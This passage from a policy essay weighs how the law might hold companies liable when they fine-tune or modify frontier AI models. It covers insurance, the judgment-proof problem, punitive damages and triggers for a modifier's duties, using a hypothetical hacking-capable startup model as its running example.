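One answer is to limit the modifier's duties to what it changed. Drug regulation works a little like this. The maker of a generic drug in the United States must show that its product matches the original in active ingredient, dosage form and strength. A modifier could similarly show that its model still met the original's safety benchmarks. In aviation, a company adding a new part to a certified aircraft must get a supplemental certificate and test how the part affects the whole aircraft.

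Engineers can predict how a new wingtip will affect an aircraft much better than anyone can predict how fine-tuning will affect a model. The original aircraft also had to meet an official safety standard, whereas American law sets none for frontier models. A company that fine-tunes a model can compare its version with the original, but if the original was already dangerous, matching it is little evidence that the new version is safe.

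The original developer would also have to help, for example by telling modifiers which tests it ran, what the results were and which changes it considers unsafe. Similarly, American makers of food additives must already tell food companies on the label how to stay within safe limits. Sharing this information would take a frontier developer little effort, and it would leave modifiers with much less excuse for not knowing.

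### Would risky work move to modifiers?

If the law regulates original developers strictly but ignores modifiers, a company can gain by shifting dangerous work to a modifier. Williams and colleagues give the example of a developer that is barred from training on certain data and sets up a subsidiary to fine-tune the model on it. They suggest holding responsible whichever company has economic authority over the work. Legislators would have a precedent, since the American frontier laws already count affiliates' revenue in determining which developers are large.

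That would deal with subsidiaries but not with independent companies. An independent company can do work that the original developer could not lawfully do, even if it was not set up to evade the law, and the developer may profit by selling it access. Developers have little incentive to rely on such companies now, because the American laws mainly require reports. The incentive would grow if legislators added a duty of care or a ban on dangerous releases.

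Modifiers could also move abroad. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, warns that strict liability rules in one country may push AI development into others. Foreign developers would still be liable for harm to people in the stricter country, but victims might struggle to collect from a company with no assets there. Fine-tuning is easier to move than original training, since a modifier needs only the weights and some rented chips. The risk of relocation is a reason for countries to agree to enforce one another's judgments, as Weil proposes, but it applies to almost any rule on AI and isn't a specific reason to exempt modifiers.

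### Small companies and harmless changes

Most modifications are not dangerous. Williams and colleagues report that Hugging Face hosted more than 900,000 models by early 2025, many of them apparently modified versions of others. Even at $1,000 each, assessing them all would cost $900 million. But very few of them derive from models near the frontier, so a rule limited to modifications of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would exempt nearly all of them.

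The fixed costs would still be a heavier burden for the smaller companies that remained. A hypothetical $200,000 assessment would equal 1 per cent of the startup's value but be negligible for a company the size of Thomson Reuters. Some small companies might give up, and others might ignore the law, hoping nobody would check. Restricting the duty to dangerous changes would help more than exempting small companies, because a small team can remove safeguards as easily as a large one.

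In 2024 the open-source community objected mainly to making original developers answer for other people's changes. R Street's *Coalition letter on California bill SB 1047* called the bill's liability rules incompatible with how people had developed and shared open-source software for decades. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* complained that an original developer would have to report safety incidents involving derivatives as well as its own model. In a letter written with Hugging Face and the research group EleutherAI, Mozilla (2024) accepted that safe development and deployment was "a shared responsibility". Presenting the letter, Mozilla stressed that open models lower barriers for startups, small businesses and universities.

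These objections give some support to post-training liability. If a developer that publishes its weights can't reasonably be held liable for what strangers do with them, then nobody is liable unless the strangers are. Volunteers who fine-tune a model and give it away are a harder case, because they have no revenue to pay for tests or insurance. Exempting all non-commercial work would protect useful research, but it would also protect someone who published a frontier model with its safeguards removed, and that model would be just as dangerous as one a company sold.

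### Is ordinary tort law enough?

Modifiers already owe ordinary duties of care, so a special rule might add little. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) concludes that negligence is the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today, and defends it as the best foundation for the law. Negligence is flexible enough to cover customised models, open releases and carelessly supplying a dangerous model. It also lets courts consider a model's public benefits, which matters for the startup because most of its customers may be using its model to repair their own networks.

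Law professor Gabriel Weil would rely on tort law even more. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) argues that liability directly addresses the central problem of frontier AI, which is that companies and their customers get most of the benefits while other people bear most of the risk.

Williams and colleagues are less confident, because victims know much less than the companies about how a model works and may be unable to prove that anyone was careless or that the carelessness caused their injuries. Courts also develop new rules slowly. Legislators could help victims by having courts presume that a particular company was responsible unless it proved otherwise. Ramakrishnan suggests that courts could do something similar themselves by letting a victim take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness if a model had clearly malfunctioned.

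Ramakrishnan's proposal would help someone whose doctor used a fine-tuned medical model that suddenly recommended a lethal dose. It would probably not help the hospital patients, because the startup's model did what its user asked, and it is hard to call that a malfunction. The patients would still have to show that selling the model in that form was careless.

Liability can even make companies less willing to look for dangers. Ramakrishnan expects frontier developers to investigate and disclose less if their findings could be used against them in court, and concludes that the country urgently needs regulation that applies before harm occurs. The incentive may be worse for modifiers, which have fewer outsiders watching them. A startup that never tests whether its model will plan an attack on a hospital avoids creating evidence for a future lawsuit and can claim that it didn't know. A legal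 duty to run the test would remove that advantage.

### When a company can't pay

Liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes, so it works badly when the company can't afford to. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that a company will treat any liability greater than its assets as if it were equal to its assets. If a court orders a startup with $20 million to pay $1 billion, the startup goes bankrupt and the victims bear the other $980 million. If the harm had been $10 billion, the startup would still have lost only $20 million. As Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* puts it, a company whose liability already exceeds its assets has no further financial reason to care how much worse the harm gets.

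The effect on precautions follows from a simple model. Let x be the amount a company spends on care, p(x) the probability of a disaster at that level of care, L the harm and A the company's assets. The best level of care for society is the one that minimises

x + p(x) × L

But if the company has to pay whenever a disaster happens, and A is smaller than L, it will choose the level that minimises

x + p(x) × A

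An extra dollar of care is worthwhile for society if it prevents more than a dollar of expected harm. The company gains only A ÷ L of that benefit, which is two cents on the dollar for the startup, so it will spend the dollar only if doing so prevents at least $50 of expected harm.

Suppose the chance of the attack is 1 per cent a year, and the startup could halve it by spending $1 million on tests and customer checks. That would prevent $5 million of expected harm. But the startup's own expected loss would fall only from $200,000 to $100,000, so on purely financial grounds it would not spend the money.

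Shavell found that the problem is smaller under negligence law, because a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing. If the precaution counts as reasonable care, taking it saves the startup the whole $200,000. The startup would then pay for a precaution that cost $150,000, but still not for one that cost $1 million. The advantage disappears if victims often fail to prove their case. If a careless startup would lose only half of the lawsuits against it, taking care saves it just $100,000, which is less than even the cheaper precaution costs. Many founders would take precautions anyway, because they don't want to hurt people or lose their company.

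*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reports strong evidence from environmental law that companies unable to pay for accidents take less care. Trout, who works for an AI insurer, also concludes that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could survive a liability of $20 billion, about the most that commercial insurers will cover for one company. Smaller developers such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not. The company figures are from mid-2025 and are badly out of date for the fastest-growing developers.

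Many modifiers are smaller still. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) finds the same problem among companies that sell AI legal services, which are often young, have little money and limit their liability by contract. Post-training liability would therefore have the least effect on some of the companies it was meant for. It would work better on large modifiers, which could lose much more.

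### Finding someone who can pay

#### Compulsory insurance

Insurance could make the startup pay the full expected cost of an attack every year, instead of a small part of the damage after one. If an attack that would do $1 billion in harm has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, a policy covering all of it would cost at least $10 million a year. If the startup could halve the risk for $1 million, it would save $5 million in premiums, so it would choose to do so. It would not buy this policy voluntarily, because 98 per cent of the premium would cover losses that would otherwise fall on the victims.

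A startup worth $20 million can't pay a premium of $10 million a year for long. That might be the right result, since a business that can't cover the harm it is expected to cause may not be worth running. If the chance of an attack were 0.01 per cent, the premium would be about $100,000 and the startup could probably afford it. Requiring every modifier to own $1 billion in assets would shut the startup out in both cases. Shavell made this objection to minimum-asset rules in 1986, using the example of a chemical plant whose owner could easily pay for the expected harm but not for the worst accident.

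However, Shavell (2005) found in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* that compulsory insurance weakens a company's incentive to reduce risk when insurers can't observe how careful the company is, and improves safety when they can. An insurer that couldn't judge the startup's precautions would charge the same premium whatever the startup did, and the startup would no longer be risking its own $20 million.

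There are good reasons to expect this problem with AI. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) describes how cyber insurers rely on questionnaires that miss important technical details. Most set premiums by a customer's revenue or industry, so better security earns little or no discount. Cyber insurers also failed to foresee a surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020, after which they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. Insurers have even less data on AI disasters. Schwarcz and Wolff therefore support SB 53's focus on reporting, which could supply some of that data.

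Trout thinks a specialist insurer could do better. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants regularly and bases its premiums partly on the results. Trout proposes a similar insurer for AI catastrophes, ideally owned by the companies it insures. But the plan is designed for a few major developers and would be hard to extend to thousands of modifiers, because insurers give large policies far more attention than small ones. It might suit a limited group of modifiers whose work is unusually dangerous.

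The law would also have to specify what the policy covered. Trout notes that existing policies almost certainly exclude failures of critical infrastructure and cap the payment for each claim. If the requirement were loosely worded, the startup could comply by buying a policy that would pay nothing after an attack on a hospital network. Insurance also isn't a substitute for liability, because a modifier that doesn't owe its victims compensation has no liability to insure. The Institute for Law & AI's *Liability and Insurance Comments* (2025), a response to California's draft expert report, argues that insurance probably won't work without liability.

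#### Turning to the original developer

Another remedy is to make a richer company liable as well. Shavell argued in 1986 that extending liability to a related party reduces risk if that party has assets at stake and can control the company that might cause the harm. An original developer that offers fine-tuning as a hosted service meets both conditions. It can inspect the training data, repeat its safety tests on the altered model and cut off a dangerous customer, so it should be liable if it does these things carelessly.

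An original developer that publishes its weights loses control of them on release. It is reasonable to hold it liable for a careless release, such as one made without checking what the model could do without safeguards. Making it pay for everything modifiers did afterwards would give it a strong reason not to publish. It could ask modifiers for a promise of reimbursement, but a promise from the startup would be worth at most $20 million.

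Liability for hosted fine-tuning also has drawbacks. Williams and colleagues warn that original developers might ban useful modifications, or keep customers' records for long periods to look for dangerous modifications. Excusing developers who miss a well-hidden danger would reduce the pressure to do either.

Some proposals would instead protect the original developer from lawsuits. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that frontier developers could opt into certification by private bodies and in return not be liable in tort when customers misuse their models. That could encourage better precautions. But if the protection also covered misuse of modified versions, it could, like Illinois's SB 3444, leave the hospital patients with only the startup to sue. Legislators could offer the protection only where an insurer or a fund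 would cover the victims' losses.

#### Penalties and funds

Weil's remedy is to make a company pay punitive damages, on top of compensation for the victims' losses, when a small incident shows that it risked a much larger one. Suppose the startup has a 50 per cent chance each year of causing such an incident, as well as the 1 per cent chance of a $1 billion disaster. A $20 million punitive award after each small incident would cost it an expected $10 million a year, the same as the expected harm from the disaster. The US Supreme Court has discouraged punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation, which would make such large penalties for small incidents hard to impose. Weil also accepts that the method fails if disasters come without warning.

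A public compensation fund could pay the patients without a trial. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes no-fault schemes of this kind as one of three approaches to harm by AI agents, along with ordinary liability and immunity in exchange for safeguards. But a fund would give the startup no reason to be careful. Trout thinks funds that rely on a flat tax, such as the American one for oil spills, are reasonable only alongside strict regulation.

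Direct regulation may deter a poor company better than any of these. A 1 per cent chance of losing everything costs the startup an expected $200,000 a year. A $1 million fine for skipping safety tests would deter it equally if inspectors caught one offender in five each year. An order to withdraw the model until the company had run the tests might deter it more, and could prevent the attack.

### What should trigger a modifier's duties?

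If a duty covers only dangerous changes, the law needs a test to identify them, and companies can get around almost any test. The table builds on a comparison by Williams and colleagues.

| Trigger | Main advantage | What it misses | How a company might avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing used | The company can estimate it in advance | Cheap removal of safeguards | Stop just below the limit |
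| Size of the modifier | Easy to measure | Dangerous work by small companies | Use a small, separate company |
| Dangerous subjects in the training data | Aims at particular harms | Changes that use other data | Classify weapons-related data as general biology |
| Altered safeguards | A fairly good sign of some dangers | New abilities | Claim that the loss was accidental |
| Greater dangerous ability | Closest to the actual danger | Dangers the tests don't cover | Choose easy tests, or run none |

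Falling prices are another problem for any trigger based on cost. R Street's coalition objected that a competitor could escape SB 1047 altogether by training a model six months later.

A rule limited to fine-tuning would also miss other ways of improving a model. Williams and colleagues cite research on improving finished models by giving them tools, better instructions or software that helps them plan. Most of the methods studied, including fine-tuning, raised test scores more than using five times as much computing power in training would have. The startup might make its model much better at hacking without changing its weights.

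Williams and colleagues therefore combine several triggers. Their scheme asks up to three questions:

1. Does the law already regulate the original model? If not, the modifier has no duties.
2. Did the modifier significantly alter the safeguards, either intentionally or knowingly? If so, it is covered.
3. If it didn't, did it have some other reason to believe that the change could create an unacceptable risk? If so, it is also covered.

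Reasons under the third question could include a warning from the original developer, a large improvement at tasks used in high-risk fields, or a large amount of computing. Williams and colleagues suggest an initial computing threshold of a tenth of that for original models, which would be 10^25 operations under the American laws. A modifier covered by the scheme would have to register with a public authority and show either that it had not raised the risk to an unacceptable level or that it had taken effective measures against that risk.

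The startup would be covered on two grounds, because it used 2 × 10^25 operations and set out to make its model better at finding security holes. A company that taught the same model to answer questions about deliveries would normally not be covered. A university that removed the model's safeguards to study them would be covered, but it could comply by keeping the altered model in a restricted environment.

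The third question is the weakest part of the scheme, because a modifier that avoids learning about a danger might claim that it had no reason to believe there was one. Legislators could close this gap by also covering companies that should have known about the danger, and by publishing a short set of tests that any modifier of a frontier model could run. The tests would also catch safeguards weakened by accident. Williams and colleagues note that official guidance, even if voluntary, might influence how courts judge reasonable care.

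They don't recommend imposing these duties yet. They would begin with voluntary guidance and with rules for original developers, and regulate modifiers only if modified models later caused enough harm. In early 2025 they found surprisingly few verified cases, perhaps because it is hard to prove that a modification caused the harm, and because reporters rarely look into whether anyone had modified the model. Waiting for evidence is sensible for frequent, minor harms but much riskier for critical ones, because the first clear case might be a catastrophe.

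Better records would make the evidence easier to collect under any rule legislators chose. EU law requires food businesses to know who supplied each product and which businesses bought it from them, so that officials can trace contamination. Modifiers of frontier models could similarly record which model they started with, what they changed and which companies received the result. If three companies had modified a model in turn, a court could see which one removed the safeguards and which one added the dangerous ability, and hold each responsible for its own part.
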